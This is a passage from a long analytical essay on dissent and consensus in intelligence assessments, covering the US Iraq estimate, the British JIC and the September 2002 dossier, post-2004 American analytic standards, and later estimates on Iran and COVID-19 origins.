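The White House released the key judgments, including the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Before the war, researchers at a Washington institute that studies nuclear proliferation (ISIS 2003) had publicised the opposition to the CIA's view of the tubes. They wrote that several government analysts felt pressured not to speak publicly.

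### The errors nobody disputed

The Iraq Survey Group's findings make it possible to check the majority's claims and the dissents together.

| Judgment in the estimate | Who dissented | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme | INR | No attempt after 1991 |
| The tubes were for centrifuges | INR, Energy | Rockets the best explanation |
| Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | INR | No evidence; Iraq apparently turned down an offer in 2001 |
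| Small drones were probably for biological agents | Air Force | One for reconnaissance, another for electronic warfare |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | Nobody | Stocks destroyed in the early 1990s; no sign of mobile plants |
| Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | Nobody | No substantial stocks or credible sign of production |
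| Iraq had kept a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Nobody | None kept after 1991 |
| Iraq was deploying missiles that broke the UN range limit | Nobody | Correct |

Seven of these eight judgments were wrong, and agencies dissented from four of the seven. The rows overlap too much to yield a success rate, but they show that a reader who took the absence of dissent as confirmation could go wrong, since three of the four undisputed judgments were false. The confidence ratings made this worse. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and only moderate confidence in their forecast of a nuclear weapon. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces these ratings.

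INR was therefore somewhat less accurate about Iraq than its reputation suggests. It accepted the chemical and biological claims, and it believed Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire even nuclear weapons-related capabilities. The Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein was still interested in a bomb but that his ability to build one had decayed since 1991.

Agencies seem to have dissented where they had evidence or expertise of their own. Energy had laboratories that could assess a tube, and the Air Force understood aircraft. No agency could examine the supposed mobile weapons plants, because nearly all the information about them came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. A foreign intelligence service would not let the Americans question him. DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him, and officials coordinating the estimate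 did not know how heavily the biological judgments depended on him. INR could have challenged a weak argument, but it could hardly object to a source whose importance nobody had explained.

Two analysts at the Army's ground intelligence centre doubted the estimate's claims about chemical weapons. They believed that Iraq had not restarted production and still had only 10 to 100 metric tons, and they later accused the official in charge of deliberately leaving out their view. The commission rejected the accusation. The centre had suggested only softer wording, such as "up to" 500 tons instead of "as much as", and it could have asked DIA, which represented it, to enter a dissent. DIA accepted the text because it thought the caveats were sufficient. A footnote with the two analysts' figure would also have overstated Iraq's stockpile.

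### Assumptions and pressure

The commission thought analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq at first. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had lied about his biological programme until 1995, and had obstructed inspectors. But the suspicion hardened into a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. After the missile gap, analysts had similarly overcorrected their estimates of Soviet missiles, but in the opposite direction.

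The Senate committee also blamed the analysis more than the deadline. In conclusions that OnTheIssues reprints, it found that the flat statements that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons went beyond the intelligence. CIA analysts told the committee that they would have preferred to begin these claims with "we assess" or "we judge". That wording would have been more accurate, but readers would still not have known that the evidence for the mobile plants came largely from one man.

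Neither explanation settles whether the administration's wish for a particular answer affected the analysts. The commission found no evidence that anyone had changed a judgment under political pressure, and the CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion. Much of the evidence behind these findings is what analysts said about themselves, and an analyst who had given in to pressure might not admit it or even be aware of it. The commission conceded that some analysts sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. One senior official described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts expected war, and said he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion.

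The dates are better evidence that pressure was not the main cause. The CIA had formed its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the debate about war, and several foreign services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The dissents also show that an agency could oppose the majority in writing a few months before an invasion. Pressure more plausibly explains Energy's vote, because its representative gave the coming war as a reason.

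CIA managers also discouraged disagreement, and kept doing so after the invasion. In late 2003 an analyst who had gone to Iraq to check Curveball's story told his superiors that it was false. His office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased, and the analyst later had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre. A colleague who pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons said that managers told him to leave too. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 the centre had still not published a corrected assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

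## Consensus drafting in Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

British intelligence made much the same mistake about Iraq in 2002, under rules that did not allow dissenting footnotes. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) issued one agreed text on each subject. In 2004 Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of the Iraq intelligence and examined several hundred of the committee's assessments. None attributed a dissenting view to a member.

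### How the committee reaches one text

The JIC dates from 1936 and since 1957 has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. An assessment usually began with a request from a policy department. The Assessments Staff, about 30 officials on loan from other departments, wrote a draft. Specialists from the interested departments argued over it in a Current Intelligence Group, and the committee debated and agreed the result at its weekly meeting.

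The heads of the three intelligence agencies and the Chief of Defence Intelligence sat on the committee with officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Treasury and other policy departments. In the American system, only intelligence organisations sign an estimate. British members had a duty to alert their own ministers to any assessment that seemed to call for action, according to the Joint Intelligence Committee.

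When the evidence did not support a single answer, the committee could describe several interpretations, provided every member accepted each one as possible. In the invented case of Ruritania, it could have written that the plant might be making either nerve agent or pesticide, but not that defence intelligence believed one and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) the other.

### One usable judgment

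Butler's witnesses, who included six former chairs of the committee, defended the practice. They told him that ministers gain little from a paper that sets out both sides of an argument without reaching a conclusion. A prime minister has too little time to settle a technical dispute, such as one about centrifuges, that specialists have been unable to resolve.

The rule also affects how members argue. In Washington, Sherman Kent could end a long dispute by offering the objector a footnote. A British chairman had to keep the discussion going until somebody gave way or found wording that both sides could accept. Once the Foreign Office had agreed to a text, it could not easily dismiss that text as another department's opinion. One witness told Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, that the chairman had no standing apart from the committee and spoke with its authority.

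A drawback of consensus drafting is that disagreements end up in the choice of verbs. Some readers told Butler that they saw deliberate distinctions between "intelligence indicates", "intelligence demonstrates" and "intelligence shows". Others told him that there was no glossary and that drafters used natural language. A specialist might therefore persuade colleagues to use "indicates", and the minister might never notice. Butler also found key judgments that omitted limitations stated elsewhere in the same paper.

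Even an attentive reader could not tell whether a cautious phrase reflected one department's passing worry or the settled opinion of every chemist in the government. The assessments did not record who had believed what, so no one could later work out which departments tended to be right.

### The Nicoll review of 1982

Committee debate works best on errors that at least one member can see. In 1982 Douglas Nicoll, a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed how well the JIC had warned of foreign aggression. His report stayed secret for many years and was more candid about the committee's failures than the inquiries the government published. He found that analysts tended to assume that whatever would restrain a British government would also restrain the leaders of a one-party state. He also found that they held on to judgments formed early in a crisis even after the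 evidence had turned against them.

The committee misjudged the risk of a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. That summer, Warsaw Pact manoeuvres brought more than 25,000 troops into the country, where the Soviet Union had previously stationed none. Most left by 19 July and the last divisions on 3 August, but the invasion began on the night of 20 August. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* quotes the committee's view that Soviet intervention was unlikely but could not be "altogether excluded". The essay attributes the error to mirror-imaging, since the committee had no direct intelligence about Soviet intentions and applied its own logic instead.

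The 1968 judgment was clear enough for a minister to use, but it was wrong. A footnote would have helped only if some department had expected the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and readers could not tell from the agreed text whether any had. If none had, the members had discussed the evidence without questioning a premise they all shared.

### The objections to the September dossier

On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The JIC had never before produced a public document, and the government had never used the committee's authority in this way to support its case. John Scarlett, the chairman, supervised the drafting.

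Brian Jones ran the section of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He returned from leave on 18 September to find that his staff had been responding to repeated drafts of the dossier at very short notice. His chemical weapons expert thought that some of its statements misrepresented the intelligence, but David Kelly, a former weapons inspector who advised the section, told Jones he thought the dossier was good.

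One of Jones's staff had already objected in writing to the judgment that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. In a memorandum to the Assessments Staff on 17 September, which the Hutton Inquiry (2004) published, the staff member called this judgment "rather strong" because it relied on a single source. The memorandum suggested writing "intelligence suggests" instead.

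Jones later gave three reasons for the section's doubts. The source was passing on what somebody else had told him. The report did not say whether the weapons were chemical or biological, although biological agents act so slowly that 45 minutes would rarely matter. The section had also seen no evidence of recent weapons production or field trials to support the report. Jones did not want the report left out. He thought "indicates" was just about acceptable in the main text, but found the summary and the prime minister's foreword too strong.

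The wording became firmer in successive drafts:

| Draft | Executive summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 September | Iraq "could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes" | Intelligence "has suggested" that the military would be able to use them |
| 16 September | Some "could be ready within 45 minutes" | The military "may be able to deploy" them |
| 19 September | Some "are deployable within 45 minutes" | The military "are able to deploy" them |

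Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, also commented on 17 September. He had noticed, as the defence analysts had, that the summary was stronger than the main text. The analysts were content with the text, but Campbell was content with the summary. Scarlett told him that the language he had queried "has been tightened". Anthony Cragg, the deputy chief of defence intelligence, later agreed that Scarlett had changed the draft in response to Campbell's points and not those of Cragg's own staff. In the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Scarlett's defence was that officials had discussed the analysts' points at a meeting before Campbell's note arrived.

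On 19 September Jones set out his own objections in a minute to Cragg and others. He accepted that Iraq had "probably" continued to make chemical agent, but had seen no intelligence that "shows" it. He objected to similar claims of certainty elsewhere in the dossier, and thought there was only weak evidence that Iraq had used mustard gas against the 1991 Shia uprising.

Cragg read the minute that evening, after Jones had left the office. It surprised him because he believed the main points had been dealt with two days earlier, when SIS vouched for the source of the 45-minute report. He decided the text was satisfactory and did not tell Scarlett. He was on leave the next day, when his chief, Air Marshal Sir Joseph French, saw the minute and approved the dossier for printing.

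The committee did not meet to approve the final draft. Its members received copies, and anyone who did not object by the deadline counted as agreeing. At the next meeting they passed a vote of thanks to Scarlett for the integrity with which he and his staff had carried out the exercise.

### The report Jones did not see

Jones's superiors told him that another report, which he could not see, justified the firm language on chemical weapons. SIS had issued it on 11 September. According to the report, Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. It came from a new source "on trial", who SIS hoped would soon supply much more, so the agency showed the report to very few people. On 12 September the head of SIS briefed Blair on the source and told him that the source was still unproven.

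Secrecy prevented a proper answer to Jones's objection that he had seen no intelligence proving continued production. His managers replied that such intelligence existed, but the few people qualified to judge its technical credibility could not examine it. The Iraq Inquiry later recounted that Butler, in his review, accepted that the source needed protection but not that this justified keeping the report from Jones's staff. He found no insuperable obstacle to showing it to them. The JIC had no reason to know that the experts had not checked the report.

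SIS withdrew the restricted intelligence report as unreliable in July 2003. That September, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wrote that it had seen the intelligence and understood why the intelligence chiefs had relied on it. The committee's report did not mention the withdrawal, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Its readers would still have thought that secret evidence had answered the doubts two officials had put on record a year earlier. In New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2006), Jones recalled his anger that the Hutton report had, in his view, ignored an attempt to cover up the truth.

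Jones's objection would probably not have appeared even in an American-style footnote, because the right to a footnote belongs to an agency and the two most senior men in defence intelligence disagreed with him. Samuel Adams had been in the same position at the CIA in 1967, as had the Army analysts who doubted the American figures for Iraq's chemical stocks. The JIC's rules hid disagreements among its members, but this disagreement stayed within defence intelligence.

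### What Butler and Chilcot concluded

Butler found that Jones had been right to object to the wording of the 45-minute claim and to the certainty about chemical weapons. Butler judged that the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them. He called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not state the committee's warnings about thin evidence clearly enough.

That vindicates Jones on how sure the government should have been, but not on what Iraq had. In The Independent, he summed up the defence intelligence experts' view by quoting a foreign colleague, who thought Saddam Hussein probably had chemical and biological weapons but could not prove it. In his minute of 19 September, Jones wrote that his section was "even more convinced" about biological agent than about chemical agent, because of reports of mobile production plants. Those reports came from Curveball,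 the Iraqi engineer whose story had also misled the Americans.

On one subject, the specialists made a stronger claim than the committee. The JIC wrote that Iraq "possibly" had plague as a weapon, while the Defence Intelligence Staff thought it "probably available". Butler could find no intelligence to support the Defence Intelligence Staff's view. Defence analysts preparing troops for war had a reason to assume the worst, but the example is evidence against the idea that the JIC simply weakened sound expert advice.

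Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry had more information than Butler's, because SIS withdrew a significant part of the underlying intelligence in September 2004, two months after Butler reported. The inquiry listed three withdrawn streams of reporting, including the 45-minute report and the one Jones had not seen. Its *Executive Summary* described an "ingrained belief" in Iraq's weapons and found that British judgments had relied too heavily on how Iraq had behaved in the past.

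The inquiry's most damaging finding about the assessments was that neither the JIC nor policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons (quoted in part in Middle East Eye's *Intelligence failures*). Jones had not proposed it either. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* reports that Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, admitted to the inquiry that in 2003 he too had felt that Iraq retained weapons. To raise the possibility, the committee would have had to ask someone to argue a case that hardly anyone believed.

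Butler recommended that the JIC make challenge a routine part of its work and occasionally hold a formal exercise as well. He noted that American estimates sometimes included dissents and degrees of confidence, which might stop readers from being more certain than the writers. He suggested that the intelligence agencies review their conventions, but did not tell the JIC to adopt footnotes.

### The changes of 2005 and the committee today

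The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) announced a modest exception to consensus drafting. The committee's minutes would record minority hypotheses raised by its members or in the Current Intelligence Groups. If the committee could not agree, the chairman would describe the dissenting views in a note on the face of the assessment. Each assessment would also carry an "Assessment Base" box stating how much intelligence it was based on.

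The government enlarged the Assessments Staff by about a third and gave a new team the standing job of challenging its drafts. The team also had to monitor unstable countries and write regular warning papers. Defence intelligence staff could now take professional concerns, including dissent, to a nominated officer. SIS and defence intelligence agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary.

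The last two measures would have helped Jones most. The chairman's note would not have applied, because the committee had reached consensus without hearing of his objection. Minutes preserve a minority view for later investigators, but a minister who reads only the assessment does not see them. The committee's papers normally stay secret for decades, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, a chairman has added a note.

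In January 2026 the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which now includes the drafting staff, still described the committee's purpose as giving ministers "agreed assessments", and its public description did not mention dissenting notes. The description emphasised common analytical standards, training for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, and a "yardstick" that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, much as Kent had wanted.

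The organisation also runs crowd forecasting, in which many people give their own probabilities for the same event. This can preserve some of the disagreement that consensus drafting loses. If half the forecasters say 20% and half say 80%, the average is 50%, but anyone with the individual answers can see the split.

Butler had objected that several members of the committee outranked its chairman. The chairman now holds the top civil service rank, permanent secretary, which makes it harder for a department to bully him. He also heads the Joint Intelligence Organisation, so the official who would write a dissenting note runs the staff who wrote the draft it criticises.

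### The British and American systems compared

| | United States, 2002 | Britain, 2002 | Britain since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees the text | Heads of intelligence agencies | Intelligence chiefs and policy departments | The same |
| Unresolved disagreement | Dissent under an agency's name | Cautious wording, or alternatives without names | Minutes; chairman's note if there is no consensus |
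| Quality of evidence | Confidence levels | Verbs and caveats | "Assessment Base" box |
| An expert whose chief disagrees | No right to a dissent | No right to a dissent | A nominated officer to hear concerns |
| Disagreement in the public Iraq paper | "Some believe" and "most analysts" | None | Government case separate from the JIC's assessment |

The aluminium tubes are the best comparison, since both governments assessed them. The American majority concluded that they were for centrifuges and printed the objections beside that conclusion. The JIC agreed on a cautious text that, in Butler's view, properly reflected the doubts. British ministers therefore received a better judgment than American officials did, though the American estimate gave its readers the means to challenge it. But the published British dossier left out the committee's caution that Iraq would have had to re-engineer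 the tubes substantially before using them in centrifuges.

Members of Congress could read the dissents in the classified American estimate, but few British ministers would have read a dissenting note on an assessment. The cabinet discussed Iraq 24 times in the year before the invasion, though ministers mostly heard oral briefings without papers circulated in advance.

Britain and the United States were both wrong about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, which shows that neither procedure was enough to correct a belief that no participant disputed. It does not show that the procedures are equally accurate. Both countries relied on Curveball and faced the same history of Iraqi deception, so their errors were not independent and are closer to one piece of evidence than two. If each system got one such question in five wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about the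 same question only 4% of the time. If both always relied on the same false reports, both would be wrong 20% of the time.

Political circumstances may also have mattered more than drafting rules. Rovner compared how the two governments used intelligence before the war and found that domestic politics explained politicisation better than the organisation of the agencies did. Leaders committed to a controversial policy had reason to want intelligence to support their case in public, whatever format the assessments took. He has also questioned Chilcot's treatment of the analysts. According to ISSF, in a scholars' review of the report he saw a discrepancy between the lapses the inquiry described and its conclusion that the assessments were reasonable, if debatable.

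Australia avoided both formats by having two agencies assess Iraq separately. The Defence Intelligence Organisation stayed sceptical throughout, while the Office of National Assessments' judgements became more assertive and less qualified on 13 September 2002. Both agencies later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not differed much. According to the Parliament of Australia, the inquiry compared their papers and disagreed.

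## American rules on alternative analysis since 2004

American agencies had the right to dissent in 2002, but none used it on Iraq's chemical or biological weapons. When Congress reorganised American intelligence two years later, it tried to make the agencies question judgments they already agreed on. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required the director to arrange for alternative analysis, reviews of the agencies' finished papers, and an official to hear analysts' complaints of bias.

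### What Congress required

The section on alternative analysis is only two sentences long. Within 180 days, the director had to set up a process and assign a person or office to ensure that the agencies challenged their own information and conclusions. Congress called this "red-team analysis" and required it only "as appropriate". It did not specify who decides when a challenge is appropriate, whether the challengers must be separate from the authors, or whether any policymaker should see the result. It asked for only one report on how the director had carried out the section. A director could therefore comply by appointing an official who seldom found a challenge appropriate.

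The rules on reviews are more demanding. The reviewer must examine finished papers regularly and choose subjects for review each year. They may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any particular paper. This avoids a weakness of the scheme that Colby's staff proposed in 1975, under which George Carver would have decided whether his own officers' work needed a devil's advocate. The reviews should cover the sources, the treatment of uncertainty, the line between evidence and assumption, and whether analysts included alternatives "where appropriate". Congress did not tell the reviewer to check whether the judgments later proved right, which Sherman Kent's office had tried to do in the 1950s.

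The complaints official can advise analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into bias or politicisation, but has no power from Congress to change a paper or attach a dissent to it. Congress also limited the service to analysts in the director's own office, excluding those at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and other agencies.

In the 2004 Act, Congress also removed a condition on including dissent in estimates. A 1992 law had required estimates to include agencies' alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", wording the Congressional Research Service was still quoting in 2011. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* now requires the council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". The council therefore has less legal room to leave out a dissent that an agency insists on.

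The new wording still protects only views that an agency holds. It would not have helped Samuel Adams, whose director disagreed with him about the enemy in Vietnam. It also mentions only estimates, although the council writes other papers that give the agencies' joint judgment. The council's members, who decide how to present a dissent, serve at the director's pleasure.

### The commission's case for troublemakers

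The presidential commission on Iraq intelligence reported in March 2005, three months after the Act. Its *Overview of the Report* says the government made its claims about Iraq's weapons "in front of the whole world" and could confirm none of them after the war.

The commission called for offices dedicated to independent analysis, with contrarians who were "licensed to be troublesome", and wanted all analysts to develop alternative hypotheses as part of their ordinary work. It also proposed mission managers, senior officials who would each take charge of a major subject, encourage competing analyses and present every agency's view to decision-makers.

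It criticised challenges that only ever take a harder line than the official estimate. Team B was such a challenge, and so, in large part, was the congressional pressure that led to the Rumsfeld Commission. On Iraq, a panel that asked only whether the threat was worse than the agencies thought would have made their estimate less accurate. Nobody had seriously argued the milder case, that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons and was hiding the fact.

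The CIA's Red Cell already had some of this freedom. But Israel's experience shows that readers can get used to a dissenting office and ignore it. The director's staff relied mainly on the commission's other idea, which was to make every analyst responsible for considering alternatives.

### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for all American intelligence analysis, in June 2007. Marchio, who joined the office's evaluation staff in August 2006, describes a wide campaign under Thomas Fingar, then deputy director for analysis, to change how the agencies worked. Fingar had earlier presented INR's sober forecast about North Korean missiles to the Senate. The standards were not entirely new, because the agencies were still using criteria for evaluating papers drawn up in 1975.

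James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources and consistent with nine rules of "tradecraft", or method. The fourth rule is analysis of alternatives, which the directive defines as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses".

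Papers should identify and assess plausible alternatives, especially when the evidence is uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious effects. They should also list indicators, which are things collectors might observe that would make an alternative more or less likely.

The rules' wording allows minimal effort. Analysts "must" consider alternative perspectives, but papers only "should" discuss them. A paper should address matters such as an alternative's assumptions, likelihood "or" implications, so covering one of these is arguably enough. Analysts may also adapt all the standards to a paper's purpose, deadline and readers.

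The directive is stricter about the vocabulary of probability, and its rules are firmer than any Kent obtained. Writers must use one of two sets of terms, in which each term has a probability range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Writers must also not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

The directive comes closest to a general rule on dissent at the end of its seventh tradecraft standard, which is mainly about changes from earlier papers. Analysts should bring significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, "to the attention of customers". This applies to every kind of paper, so had it existed in 2002 it would have covered the short articles on Iraq in the president's daily brief, which often left out uncertainty.

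ODNI also began letting analysts from other agencies bring complaints to its own complaints official, now called the Analytic Ombuds. They must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those would not protect their confidentiality. The ombuds has no other job and reports to the deputy director who runs the reviews of finished papers. An analyst in Adams's position could now ask someone outside the CIA to look into his complaint. The ombuds might publicise the problem, as happened in January 2021 with intelligence on election interference, but the president would still not see the analyst's figure in the estimate.

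### How evaluators score a paper

ODNI selects subjects each year and reviews samples of the agencies' papers on them. Each agency also reviews its own papers against the same standards and reports annually to ODNI. Evaluators grade papers on each tradecraft standard, using a published four-grade scale from poor to excellent.

Grades are useful only if different evaluators tend to award the same ones. Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher who studies reasoning, criticised the design of the scale in a blog post (van Gelder 2019). In the same year Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues published *Better Together*, an independent test of the standards in which 15 people used a scale based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had been trained, any one person's ratings had poor reliability. Averaged ratings were much more reliable, and the researchers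 recommended at least three raters for each report.

Averaging helps because one rater's severity partly cancels another's leniency. Reliability runs from 0, where scores are pure noise, to 1, where raters agree perfectly on how the papers compare. If a single rater has a reliability of *r*, the standard formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*), so 0.4 would rise to about 0.67. An agency that used one evaluator per paper might therefore praise or criticise an analyst largely by chance.

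The directive provides for ODNI to report its findings to Congress and the agencies, but does not require it to publish them. Even if published, the scores would measure how a paper was written. One tradecraft standard is accurate judgment, but an evaluator cannot know whether a new forecast will come true. ODNI could check whether high scores predict accuracy by reviewing the same papers some years later, which is easier now that writers have to attach probability ranges to words such as "likely".

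### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the agencies published the key judgments of *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, an estimate Congress had required by law. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. This was a sharp change from 2005, when they had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to build such weapons. They explained the change in a table, published with the new judgments, that compared the two estimates.

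The disagreement over confidence appeared in brackets below the first judgment. The agencies had high confidence that the activities they knew about had stopped for at least several years. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that this meant the entire programme had stopped. The two groups had the same evidence that known work had stopped, but disagreed about how much work they might have missed.

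The council also disagreed with its own paper, which was unusual, though Allen Dulles had done the same in 1956. It recorded its doubt in the same sentence as the Energy Department's. INR separately judged that Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2013, while the main text gave a range of 2010 to 2015.

Anyone who read only the opening sentence could still be badly misled, and not only about confidence. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on weapons and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was continuing and was the slowest part of making a bomb. The definition affected the headline more than the dissent on confidence did, although the dissent was properly labelled.

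The Congressional Research Service reported that many people considered the release of the judgments problematic because diplomacy with Iran was under way. The agencies apparently published them before sending them to Congress. Donald Kerr, the deputy director, said only that publication was in the interest of national security. Two years later, Congress asked for regular reports on such programmes rather than another estimate.

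In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated nuclear weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some related activities had continued afterwards. The agencies were therefore right that the main effort had halted, and the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were right to be less sure that the halt covered the whole weapons program.

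### Separate positions on the origin of COVID-19

In May 2021 President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to reassess how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The agencies did not agree, and in August ODNI published a summary showing how many held each position and with what confidence. ODNI updated the count in June 2023, after the Energy Department changed its position. The CIA announced in January 2025 that it had also changed its position.

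| Most likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | After the CIA's change, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an infected animal | Four agencies and the council, low confidence | The same | The same |
| Laboratory or research incident | FBI, moderate confidence | FBI, moderate; Energy, low | FBI, moderate; Energy and CIA, low |
| Undecided | Three agencies | Two agencies | One agency |

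Because the assessment of COVID-19's origins set out the agencies' positions separately, a reader could see that most of the agencies with an opinion had little confidence in it, and that a later change by one agency did not reflect a discovery by all of them. Consensus drafting would have reduced these positions to a sentence saying that both an animal origin and a laboratory origin were plausible. ODNI even described disagreement within the three undecided agencies, which American estimates seldom do. Some of their analysts favoured an animal origin, some favoured a laboratory origin, and others thought the two equally likely.

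The agencies also agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. They attributed their differences largely to how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers, and said what might change their minds, such as information linking the earliest cases to a particular place or to exposure at work.

The format left out information that readers needed to weigh the positions. The 2021 summary did not name the agencies, so readers could not tell which positions came from organisations with strong biological expertise. In 2023 ODNI named the FBI and the Energy Department and noted that they favoured a laboratory origin for different reasons, but it did not give them. The Iraq estimate had shown why the reasons matter, because Energy and the CIA had backed the same conclusion with incompatible arguments. Agreement between two agencies that reason differently may strengthen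 a conclusion, unless each has good grounds for rejecting the other's reasoning.

The published wording also broke the directive's rule against combining confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Four agencies assessed "with low confidence" that an animal origin was "most likely". A hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean that the agencies thought an animal origin improbable.

### Whether a mandate produces token alternatives

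Critics of mandatory alternatives expect analysts to supply weak ones. The analyst who writes the alternative has usually just finished arguing for the main judgment, and will have more work if the alternative turns out to be convincing. In the invented case of Ruritania, a token alternative might read:

> Ruritania has probably resumed production of nerve agent. It is possible, but unlikely, that the plant makes pesticide.

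The second sentence gives the reader almost nothing to use. It may even do harm, because an official could infer that somebody had tested the pesticide theory and rejected it. A serious attempt would look more like this:

> Ruritania has probably resumed production of nerve agent. The main alternative is that the plant makes pesticide, which requires the same chemicals. The pesticide explanation would become more likely if new photographs show no air filters, or if the plant begins to supply local farms.

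Scoring papers has some value, since an evaluator should mark the first version down for giving no reasons or indicators, but it cannot make the author look hard for an alternative that nobody has thought of. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review in which senior officials found that estimates "rarely represent new analysis", because the drafters were usually drawing on their own earlier papers. Those drafters are badly placed to notice an assumption that runs through all their work.

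The Iran and COVID-19 papers are not good evidence that the mandate overcomes this. The alternatives in both were serious because agencies believed them, and Smith's 1950 rules would already have let those agencies dissent. Better evidence would be a paper on which every agency agreed at first and the required alternative then led someone to change the judgment or collect new evidence, but few such papers are public.

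Some policymakers may also misuse a serious alternative. The Congressional Research Service warned that people in a public debate could "cherry pick" whichever view suited them. Stating how likely each view is makes this a little harder, because anyone who quotes the pesticide theory would have to leave out that the analysts thought it unlikely.

The mandate for alternative analysis is easiest to defend where it makes analysts name indicators. An analyst who does not believe the pesticide theory can still say what photographs would support it, and another analyst can check for them six months later, whatever the first one's motives were. The 1974 proposal to attach an artificial dissent to unanimous estimates included no such test.

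### The duties after the cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would lose more than 40% of its staff. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote long-range papers on how the world might develop. That December Congress amended the rules on analysis, keeping the main duties but changing the requirements for reporting to Congress about them.

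| Duty | Position after December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alternative analysis, "as appropriate" | Unchanged |
| Agencies' alternative views in estimates | Unchanged |
| Reviews of finished papers | Still required, but without a yearly briefing to Congress |
| Survey of intelligence staff on objectivity | New, and annual |
| Official to hear analysts' complaints | Unchanged |
| Yearly report to Congress on complaints | Must list each paper that drew one; lapses in December 2027 |
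| Yearly training in Directive 203 | Must be a separate course and explain how to report concerns; lapses in December 2027 |

Congress had been reducing its reporting requirements for the reviews for some time. It originally required a written report each year, and in 2019 accepted a briefing instead. The earlier text of the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* required the director to brief the intelligence committees, the agency heads and the heads of analytic training on every review. According to notes in a later copy of the Code, Congress repealed that requirement in December 2025. The committees will now learn which papers analysts complained about, but the law no longer entitles them to an annual account of the papers that ODNI's evaluators found weak. Under Directive 203, officials must still prepare their findings for Congress, though a director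 can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

The complaints system has more legal support than it did in 2004. The U.S. Code section *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* requires the CIA to have its own ombudsman, an annual survey and a procedure for complaints about bias or politicisation. Under this law, the CIA analyst whose director accused him of "making waves" over Curveball would have had a formal way to complain, though the ombudsman works for the same agency as the managers he would have been accusing.

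Evaluation was still under way in the spring of 2026, when Marchio's book described him as still working as an evaluator of analytic standards. It is harder to tell from the law how much of it continues, because Congress requires the director to assign the reviews to "an individual or entity", and one person without a staff would satisfy that.

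## Dissent and political pressure in American assessments, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, American officials accused one another of politicising intelligence on Russia's role in the 2016 election, China's role in the 2020 election, and the Venezuelan government's links to a criminal gang. By 2026 the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council. The accusers used "politicisation" to mean at least three different harms.

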